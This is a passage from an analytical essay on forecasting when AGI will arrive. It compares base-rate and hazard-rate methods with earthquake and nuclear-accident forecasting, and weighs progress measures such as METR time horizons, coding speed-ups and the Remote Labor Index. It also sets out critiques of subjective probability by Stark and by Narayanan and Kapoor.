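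The USGS uses a mean interval of about 500 years between ruptures of the whole margin, at around magnitude 9. Its 2025 fact sheet gives a 10% chance in the next 50 years from a Poisson model and 15% from a Brownian model. Wang and colleagues get 9.8% for the 50 years from 2022, using a Weibull curve. Some of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. Replacing Stein and colleagues' bell curve with a Brownian distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation raises the probability from 7.4% to about 12%.

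For southern Cascadia, the fact sheet gives about 30%. It also counts smaller ruptures there, of about magnitude 8, which shortens the mean interval to between 300 and 350 years. The USGS warns that it is unclear how to apply a time-dependent model where earthquakes vary so much in size.

### Disputes over the Cascadia record

All these calculations take the list of earthquakes as given. Much of the list comes from turbidites, which Goldfinger (2011) traced back about 9,800 years, estimating an average interval of 500–530 years. Atwater, Carson and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking turbidite paleoseismology along the Cascadia subduction zone*, objected that along one path down the slope, the number of turbidites seemed to depend more on the supply of sediment than on shaking. If a slope has no loose sediment, an earthquake can leave no turbidite there.

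Matching layers between cores is also difficult. *Turbidite correlation for paleoseismology* (Nieminski, Sylvester and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm that stretches and squeezes the measurements from two cores to find their best alignment. Only a few pairs of cores matched better than randomly stacked turbidites did. Dating is also less certain than it once seemed. *Sensitivity testing of marine turbidite age estimates along the Cascadia subduction zone* (Staisch, 2024) updated the radiocarbon calibration for seawater, and the dates of layers thought to come from the same earthquake generally became more scattered.

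Other work supports the method. Howarth, Orpin and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fault source, ground motions and marine turbidites*, found that the deposits from New Zealand's 2016 Kaikōura earthquake were predictably related to the shaking. Hill, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread abyssal turbidites record megathrust earthquake-triggered landslides and coseismic deformation*, traced buried landslide debris off northern California to the turbidites it became. Their site has no submarine canyon to carry river sediment down from the shelf, so floods are an unlikely cause. The ages of the turbidites there match, within dating error, those of turbidites along the whole margin.

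Geologists are still revising the dates. *2025 QG&G Kirk Bryan Award* (Padgett, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to map partial and full ruptures over 14,000 years, using radiocarbon measurements more than five times as precise as before. *Refining Time-Dependent Probabilities of Full-Margin Rupture Along the Cascadia Subduction Zone* (Milliner, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) compares a 2025 update of Goldfinger's chronology with two others from 2021. The choice of chronology changed the probability of a full-margin rupture within 50 years by up to 6–7%, but it made little difference whether the model used a Brownian, Weibull, lognormal or bell curve.

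### One interval, or none

A single complete interval gives a very loose estimate of the mean, as the first row of the small-sample table shows, and no estimate of the aperiodicity, since one number has no spread. The Whittier site on California's Elsinore fault has two dated earthquakes, and therefore one complete interval. Parsons found that aperiodicities from 0.1 to 0.99 reproduced its record almost equally well. His 95% range for the mean was 690 to 2,610 years in the Brownian model and 410 to 4,610 in the Poisson model. Some of even this limited information comes from the empty stretches before the first earthquake and after the second.

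Where dated earthquakes are scarce or absent, seismologists use measurements of the fault. Nomura and Ogata's *Bayesian forecast with uncertain occurrence data in a BPT renewal process* builds a prior for the mean interval by dividing the slip in one earthquake by the average slip per year. If a fault moves 4 meters in each earthquake and its long-term rate is 2 centimeters a year, the mean interval should be about 200 years. *Integration of geological and seismological data for the analysis of seismic hazard*, a study of Japan, also uses slip and strain rates where there are too few dates. Seismologists have to estimate the aperiodicity from other faults.

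AGI has no agreed equivalent of slip. Parsons's procedure could still be applied to the 70 years without an arrival. Under a Poisson model, the proportion of simulated histories with no arrival in 70 years keeps rising toward 1 as the mean gets longer. The result therefore depends on the longest mean the forecaster tests, and there is no observed average from which to set that limit. If the limit is 1,000 years, the means in the tally average about 560 years, and AGI has a 2.7% chance of arriving within ten years. If the limit is 10,000 years, the average is about 5,100 years and the chance is 0.4%.

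## Setting the rate from near misses and measured progress

The count of arrivals was zero in 1966, when the best programs played a fair game of checkers, and it is still zero in 2026, when AI systems have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Many forecasters conclude that the count is the wrong thing to look at, and would rather measure how far researchers have come towards AGI and how fast they are progressing.

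For half a century, engineers have studied rare accidents such as nuclear meltdowns by examining the smaller faults that could lead to them, because they cannot wait for enough accidents to calculate a rate.

### Reactors before and after Three Mile Island

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which calculated the chance of a severe accident at a commercial nuclear plant from the failure rates of the plant's parts. The study could not base its estimate on a count of past accidents because no large US power reactor had yet suffered severe core damage.

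The analysts drew an event tree for each way trouble could start, such as a loss of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. At each branch, a safety system either works or fails. A second diagram, the fault tree, traces each system's failure back to human mistakes or faults in pumps, valves and power supplies. Engineers can estimate how often these occur. Suppose a plant loses its feedwater once a year, the backup pumps fail in 1 of every 1,000 such losses, and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 cases where the pumps have failed. This sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years. By adding up the rates of all the sequences, the analysts estimated the rate of core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

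The total leaves out any sequence that nobody thought to draw. In the example, suppose one loss of feedwater in 10,000 comes with a fire that disables both the backup pumps and the emergency cooling. The true rate is then 11 in 100,000, eleven times the calculated rate, even though every number in the original tree was right.

In 1978 a review committee urged the NRC to rely more on operating experience and to analyze accident "precursors, as they occur" (quoted in Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time.

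The NRC set up a precursor program that summer. Its first major report, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), covered 1969 to 1979. The analysts screened about 19,400 fault reports that plants were legally required to file and picked out 169 precursors. For each one, they took what had already gone wrong as given and used event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event with a 1-in-100 chance of leading to core damage counts as a hundredth of an accident. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives a rate of 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

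That is 46 times the 1975 figure. In 1,000 reactor-years (for example, a hundred reactors running for ten years), the 1975 rate gives a 5% chance of at least one severe accident, and the precursor rate gives 90%. A later NRC account calls the report controversial because its estimate was so high.

The precursor estimate came three years after Three Mile Island and counted the accident, so it was not a prediction of it. But an NRC summary, which gives a range of 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000, lists two other major contributors, a cable fire in 1975 and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978. Someone who had done the same study at the start of 1979 would already have had two of the three largest warnings.

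A rate estimated this way can also change quickly. For 1980 and 1981, analysts found 58 precursors but put the rate at 1.6 in 10,000, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer cases of one failure causing another. The number of precursors with more than a one-in-a-million chance of core damage fell from 33 in 1987 to 5 in 1997. But Sattison warns against reading an overall trend into the program's reports, because the selection rules and the models kept changing.

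AI research has no event tree, so nobody can calculate the chance that a system able to do a week's programming will lead to AGI within a year. Forecasters instead extend a measure of progress until it reaches a level they consider sufficient. They can easily set the rate too high this way, by forgetting something AGI needs that the measure leaves out. Adding up only the routes to AGI they can name will set the rate too low, as it did for the 1975 analysts.

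### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty in human hours, and the model itself may finish much faster.

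The longest horizon was about five hours in January, when Cotra made the forecasts she revisits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A model released soon afterwards had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a work week, and that it doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 through 2025, it took a little over six months to double.

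If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, it reaches a threshold H* after d × log₂(H*/H) months. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and compares the current pace with a slower pace close to the earlier trend.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
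| A century of work (200,000 hours) | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it extrapolated to a month of work but did not say that this would amount to AGI. At the current pace, raising the threshold from a year of work to a century delays the date by only two years, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings.

The table assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the century threshold would be 26 months away instead of 44, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. If each took 10% more time, the threshold would be 80 months away. It is hard to tell from the past trend which is right, because small changes in pace are difficult to see in noisy data.

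Measurement error has less effect on the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

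Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether human time is a good scale for difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in AI time horizons came from crossing this easier range. The best current models are well past it, so the finding is more of a problem for the older part of the trend than for the recent part.

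### From faster coding to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict the arrival of a more definite milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI that a leading AI company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. Such a system would fall well short of AGI, but the group expects it to speed up the research leading to AGI.

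The group's original model used METR's horizon to set how capable an automated coder must be. According to its mid-2026 update, nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, and perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note on the original model, reports that the parameter for this question could by itself move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, which gives the estimate of around 2032.

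The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. A simple version of the calculation uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters. He thinks AI makes coders twice as fast today, expects the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double every five months, and puts the threshold for an automated coder at a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, AI would reach the threshold in spring 2028.

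The threshold again matters least. Raising it to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Lowering today's speed-up to 1.2, the top of the range METR found in one study, adds a year. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten adds 21 months.

The doubling time also has the weakest support. It comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a speed-up of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. That implies a doubling time of about two months, which the group lengthened to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was unusually good for its date. The first survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. The group suspects that staff overestimate the speed-up, but notes that a constant bias would leave most of the growth intact. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought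 progress was slower.

METR has begun to measure such gains directly. In a pilot study (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than a survey because nobody had to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise, but it covers only one task.

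METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence about a whole company, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

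The group's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates for an automated coder. This agreement is fairly weak evidence for those dates, though Kokotajlo takes it as a reason for more confidence. The same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. The methods also share one model of how fast computing power and algorithms improve, so an error there would shift all the dates together.

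### The Remote Labor Index

Time horizons and coding speed-ups are measured mainly on software work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

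A rise of 39 points in 13 months is fast, but it does not give a date by itself, because two measurements are not enough to tell which growth curve is right. If the score kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 100% in the summer of 2028. If the odds of success instead kept growing by the same factor each month, the score would be about 95% by the end of 2027 and would never quite reach 100%.

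It is also unclear what score AGI would get. A second human professional given the same projects would not match the first every time, so the human level is probably below 100%. But the index covers only work that someone can specify in advance and deliver remotely, so even a perfect score would not show that a system can manage people, learn a job over several months or decide which projects are worth doing.

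### Turning a date into a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. To compare a median with a hazard rate, suppose that the rate r is constant and that the median is m years away. The chance of no arrival by then is exp(−rm) = 1/2, so

r = ln 2 / m, or about 0.69/m.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the median for full automation at 2040. The middle of 2040 is 13.6 years after November 2026, which implies a rate of 5.1% a year and a 40% chance within ten years. Erdil and Sevilla also proposed the time-invariant Laplace rule, which gives 1.4% a year and 12.5% over the decade. The two estimates are compatible because Erdil and Sevilla offered the rule for people with little other information.

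Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that debate on his podcast, expects a much earlier date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. He gives no probability, but if "by 2030" means even odds by the end of that year, the implied rate is 17% a year.

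Two other estimates from the same month are even higher. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

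| Basis | Event | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | AGI | 1.4% |
| Erdil: even odds by 2040 | Full automation | 5% |
| Patel: by 2030, read as even odds | AI matches the best experts in every field | 17% |
| Kokotajlo: at least even odds before 2029 | AI surpasses every human expert | 33% or more |
| Christiano: one in three within a year | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 41% |

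The rates are only roughly comparable because they are for different events. Full automation probably includes physical work, so AGI as defined here could come earlier than Erdil's 2040, which would make his rate for AGI higher than 5%. Christiano describes a superintelligence well beyond AGI, so his rate for AGI should be at least as high as the one shown.

These forecasters are also not a random sample of experts. The largest survey of AI researchers, which the group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 participants, is more representative but predates most of the progress described above. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, which should be nearly the same thing, they gave 2116. The implied rates are 2.9% and 0.7% a year. The wording of the question changed the rate by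 a factor of four, so it is a larger source of error than any sampling problem.

A constant rate is a rough summary of what any of these people believe. Someone who thinks AGI depends on a trend reaching a threshold expects the hazard to be low at first and high near the predicted date. A bell curve centered on the start of 2040 with a standard deviation of five years has the same median as a constant rate of about 5% a year, but its hazard rises from 0.3% a year at the start of 2027 to 16% a year at the start of 2040.

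The rate can also be highest early. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gives an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, if companies go as fast as they technically can. The implied rate is about 26% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the next five years. This forecaster must think that if the coder has not arrived by 2030, either the trend was misleading or some obstacle has appeared. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to apply Christiano's 41% to each of the next ten years.

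### How strong the new evidence has to be

Working backwards from the newer forecasts also shows how strong the evidence from AI progress must be to justify them. Elapsed time alone gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 7. Erdil's 40% is odds of 2 to 3. To raise the odds that much, the state of AI in 2026 must be about 4.7 times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off.

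That seems a modest requirement. If AGI were still 50 years away, it would be surprising to see AI match professionals on two in five of a set of freelance projects, up from one in forty a year earlier. Patel's forecast requires a higher ratio, of about 31, because at 17% a year the chance within ten years is 81%.

Someone who starts from Davidson's central 2.6% needs stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 25 to reach Erdil's figure and about 160 to reach Patel's. Whether the measurements provide evidence that strong depends on how often AI has made rapid progress on tests without getting much closer to AGI, and nobody has good data on that. Time horizons, coding speed-ups and scores on freelance projects rose together, largely because the same models improved. Treating them as three independent ratios of 5, which multiply to 125, would count much of the same evidence more than once and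 greatly exaggerate its strength.

### Whether the tests measure real work

Time horizons and similar scores are evidence about AGI only if they reflect ability at ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolations put the length of task AI can complete with 80% success at 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

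If the two horizons grow at the same pace, a 33-fold gap is a lag of only five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the dates in the table of thresholds will be far too early, though four months is a short record to project from. Naam also discusses a criticism about impossible tasks. If a quarter of the requests in a company's data were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% success.

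Other evidence agrees with Naam's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

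The likely cause is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, and it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tests are also biased toward tasks with checkable answers, because those are the easiest to score.

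Patel accepts much of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits their usefulness. But he argues that AI research is unusually easy to check. A company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can test by experiment. AI that is good only at easily checked problems could still speed up AI research, and the faster research could then produce the missing abilities. As evidence that this has begun, he cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

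Erdil mainly disagrees with this last step. For progress to speed up sharply, better AI has to keep finding large improvements while computing power stays fixed. He gives that a 10–20% chance within three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The failure of AI-designed evaluations somewhat supports Erdil's view, since designing evaluations is part of AI research and a computer cannot easily score it. It is weaker evidence about making training cheaper, where the tests show the fastest gains.

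In the forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects to extending these curves at all. He argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because "one small step in score could mean a giant leap for capability", or the reverse. If so, nobody can tell whether a straight line on such a chart represents steady progress. The Remote Labor Index shows the problem because the predicted date depends on whether one extends the score or the odds. METR's horizon is less open to this objection because an hour of human work means something outside the test, although Fithian found that equal multiples of it are not equally hard. The coding speed-up may be the best scale of the three because doubling a team's output has the same practical meaning at any level.

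### From capability to effects

Someone could accept all the trends and still expect slow change. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart contains no information about hiring, law or how long companies take to reorganize.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this argument in a November 2026 essay. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

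The argument about institutions hardly affects the date of AGI as defined here, which requires only that the software exist and cost no more than a person. It matters much more for transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on society. Suppose AGI arrives at Erdil's implied rate of 5.1% a year, only AGI can have such an effect, and institutions then take five years to adapt. Transformative AI could then arrive within ten years only if AGI arrived within five, so its probability over ten years would be about 22%, compared with 40% without the delay. The delay could be shorter if AI does much of the reorganizing, and narrower systems could transform the economy before anyone builds AGI.

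## Doubts that such a probability means anything

The ten-year forecasts for AGI so far range from under 1% to about 80%, depending on the method and the starting assumptions. Some critics doubt that such a number is the probability of anything. Statisticians have made this argument most fully about earthquakes.

### What 0.7 ± 0.1 could mean

In 1999 the USGS put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030 at 0.7 ± 0.1. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), the Berkeley statisticians Philip Stark and David Freedman tried to work out what the figure meant and concluded that the standard interpretations of probability don't apply to it. Stark's *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022) covers these interpretations in more detail.

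The oldest interpretation of probability treats outcomes as equally likely when a system is symmetrical, like a die, but an earthquake fault has no such symmetry. On the frequency interpretation, the probability of heads is the proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses, but nobody can repeat the years to 2030 to see how often an earthquake comes. One could count other 30-year periods instead, but Stark denies that a past rate is automatically a probability. Suppose you learn that one person in your group of 100 is called Philip. It would be silly to ask for the chance that it is you, even though the rate is 1 in 100. If you learn instead that one of the group will die next year, it seems natural to say that your chance is 1%, but this is a probability only if something like a lottery picks the victim, and not if an assassin is going to shoot the tallest person.

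The same objection applies to the 12.5% that the time-invariant Laplace rule gives for AGI. That probability comes from assuming a Poisson process, but a laboratory's success in a given year isn't determined by lottery. The complaint that AGI has no meaningful "first trial" is a narrower form of this objection. Stark credits Freedman with a "rabbit theorem", that nobody can pull a rabbit from a hat without first putting one in. Letting the hazard rise with time doesn't help. Stark compares earthquake forecasting to a dispute over an imaginary deck of cards, in which some experts want to add high cards when none has come up for a while.

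That leaves the subjective interpretation, in which 0.7 measures how strongly someone believes the earthquake will come. It can handle events that happen only once, but Stark objects that the number then describes the forecaster's state of mind rather than the fault. People are poor judges of probability, and he sees no reason why one person's belief should matter to anyone else. He also quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who pointed out that a probability of one-half can come from a fair coin, from having no information or from not bothering to think. The subjective interpretation fits the USGS figure especially poorly, because the figure came from a mixture of maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion and simulations, and may not match what any one person believed.

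Stark is more sympathetic to treating a probability model as a set of predictions to check against data. For large earthquakes, this checking is very slow. An earthquake of that size in the Bay Area before 2030 would favor a forecast of 0.7 over one of 0.35 by only 2 to 1, and the absence of one would favor the lower forecast by about as much.

This is a strong case against treating either number as a measured property of the world, such as the half-life of a radioactive element. It is weaker against forecasters who say they are reporting a degree of belief, as Davidson does, though they still have to explain why anyone else should adopt that belief.

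### What the error bar leaves out

Stark and Freedman call the ± 0.1 shaky too. The USGS working group combined several models where experts disagreed on which to use. The spread among the results measures how much those models differ, but not how large an error they might all share.

Stark makes the general point with a list of climate forecasts. An interval calculated from the list's mean and standard deviation is a 95% confidence interval only if the numbers are a random sample or contain random measurement errors. Forecasts from models that researchers happened to build meet neither condition. Running each model thousands of times with different inputs doesn't fix this, because the computer only calculates what the models' assumptions imply.

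Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that all the USGS models are badly wrong and, if they are, considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The estimate falls only from 0.70 to 0.66, but the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. The 20% is itself a guess that can't be derived from any earthquake model.

### Probabilities of catastrophe from AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a skeptic.

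A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, but they think extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for this method to work. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

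A forecaster can also use a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computation the brain performs and assume that AGI needs about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than those used for asteroids. The assumptions also don't address loss of control.

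Finally, forecasters' track records can't settle who is right about the risk of extinction from AI. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters tried to persuade each other. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the general forecasters. The experts' 75th percentile was at least 100 times the general forecasters' 25th percentile. Past scores are little help here because overestimating very small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

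They accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities, but they object that governments might restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting open AI models, on the basis of numbers nobody can justify to the public. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A commenter on the essay replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should help in that case too. That seems right. It is hard to be confident about what would raise a risk that nobody can estimate.

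Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable, because benchmark results and economic effects are neither unique nor rare. AGI is a difficult case because it is so vaguely defined. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the aggregate forecast of human–machine parity by 2040 was 96%. They agree with that number, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they think gives policymakers very little information.

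The argument about track records is much weaker for AGI than for extinction. Davidson's central inputs give 2.6% for the next ten years, and Erdil's median implies 40%. If AGI arrives in that time, that result alone will favor the higher forecast by 15 to 1. Otherwise, the evidence will favor the lower one by only 1.6 to 1. AGI also has better reference classes, though Davidson himself considers them weak. Narayanan and Kapoor's November 2026 essay with Bommasani shows that they have not become dismissive of AI since 2024.

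### Acting on a degree of belief

Stark allows that the subjective interpretation may be workable for personal decisions, such as how to bet one's own money. Many decisions about AGI are of this kind. A student choosing a career or a charity dividing its budget needs to weigh the possibility that AGI comes soon against the possibility that it doesn't, and can do so without a long-run frequency.

Defenders of subjective probability often go further and say that rational beliefs must follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to AGI arriving by 2036 and 60% to its not arriving by then. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would then spend $1.20 and get back only $1 either way. Stark replies that nobody has to bet on everything. In any case, the argument only rules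 out inconsistent beliefs. A forecaster who says 2.6% and 97.4% avoids this guaranteed loss, and so does one who says 40% and 60%.

A more practical reply is that people's choices reveal something like a probability even when they don't state one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if AGI arrived within ten years. If only money matters, the precaution is worth buying when the probability of arrival in that time is above 5%. An official who calls the probability meaningless and turns the precaution down has made the same choice as someone who thinks the probability is below 5%. The USGS likewise defended its 1999 forecast by arguing that acting on the odds of future earthquakes would save lives and property.

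Stark would rather start with a budget and ask how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a building than ask how to give it a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. This is sensible advice, since engineers understand buildings better than they understand earthquake faults. But someone still has to decide whether to spend $10 million or $100 million, and whether to spend it on this building or on a hospital elsewhere. Those choices depend partly on how likely a damaging earthquake is, even if nobody writes down a figure.

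### Using a range of priors

A forecaster can admit to knowing very little and still use probability. With imprecise probability, the forecaster replaces the single prior with a set of priors they consider reasonable, updates each one separately on the evidence, and gives the range of resulting probabilities as the forecast.

Using a set of priors addresses one of Stark's complaints. He points out that if we know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0 and 1, a uniform prior adds information we don't have. Laplace's rule starts with that uniform prior. A set can include many priors without favoring any of them.

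The table applies the method to AGI, using Davidson's framework with yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probabilities in the set | Ten-year forecast in 1956 | Ten-year forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.0% to 9.2% | 0.9% to 5.6% |
| 1/1000 to 1/2 | 1.0% to 91% | 0.9% to 12.3% |
| Everything between 0 and 1 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 12.5% |

Seventy years of failure sharply lower the top of the range in the last two rows but hardly affect the bottom. Any weighted average of the priors in a set gives a forecast within that set's range.

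The range is enough for many decisions. In the first row, it runs from 0.9% to 5.6%. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.5%, and so under every prior in the set. If it would prevent only $10 million, the threshold is 10%, and it is not worth buying under any of them. At $30 million the threshold is 3.3%, and the answer depends on the prior. The forecaster then needs a further rule, such as limiting the worst regret, which Davidson suggested in reply to Halpern.

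A forecaster who uses a set of priors still has to decide which ones to leave out, and that decision is as much a matter of judgment as choosing a single prior. Extending the first row down to 1/3000, for example, would lower the bottom of the range from 0.9% to 0.3%. Even the last row fixes the number of virtual successes at one. If that number can take any value, the range in 2026 goes back to 0% to 100%, because someone who starts with a huge number of virtual successes learns almost nothing from 70 failures. If the set includes every possible prior, no evidence can narrow the range. Reporting a range is still more honest than reporting a single figure, because it shows how much the answer depends on the prior.

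### Two forecasts for the Nankai Trough

Japan's government recently had to choose between publishing one number and publishing several in its earthquake forecast for the Nankai Trough, a subduction zone off the country's Pacific coast. At least nine great earthquakes have struck there since 684, most recently in 1946, and the government estimates that the worst case would kill about 298,000 people. Until September 2025, its official forecast was a probability of about 80% that another great earthquake would strike within 30 years.

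That figure came from the "time-predictable" model. In this model, strain builds steadily, but some earthquakes release more of it than others, so the wait for the next one is longer after a larger slip. Seismologists estimated the size of past slips from records of how far each earthquake had raised the ground at Murotsu, a harbor in Kochi prefecture.

Records of the uplift exist for only three earthquakes, in 1707, 1854 and 1946, and so cover only two completed intervals. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official summary of the revised forecast, puts the uplifts at 1.83, 1.13 and 1.02 meters. The waits after the first two earthquakes were 147 and 91 years, or about 80 years per meter in both cases. At that rate, the wait after the 1946 earthquake would last 82 years and end in 2028.

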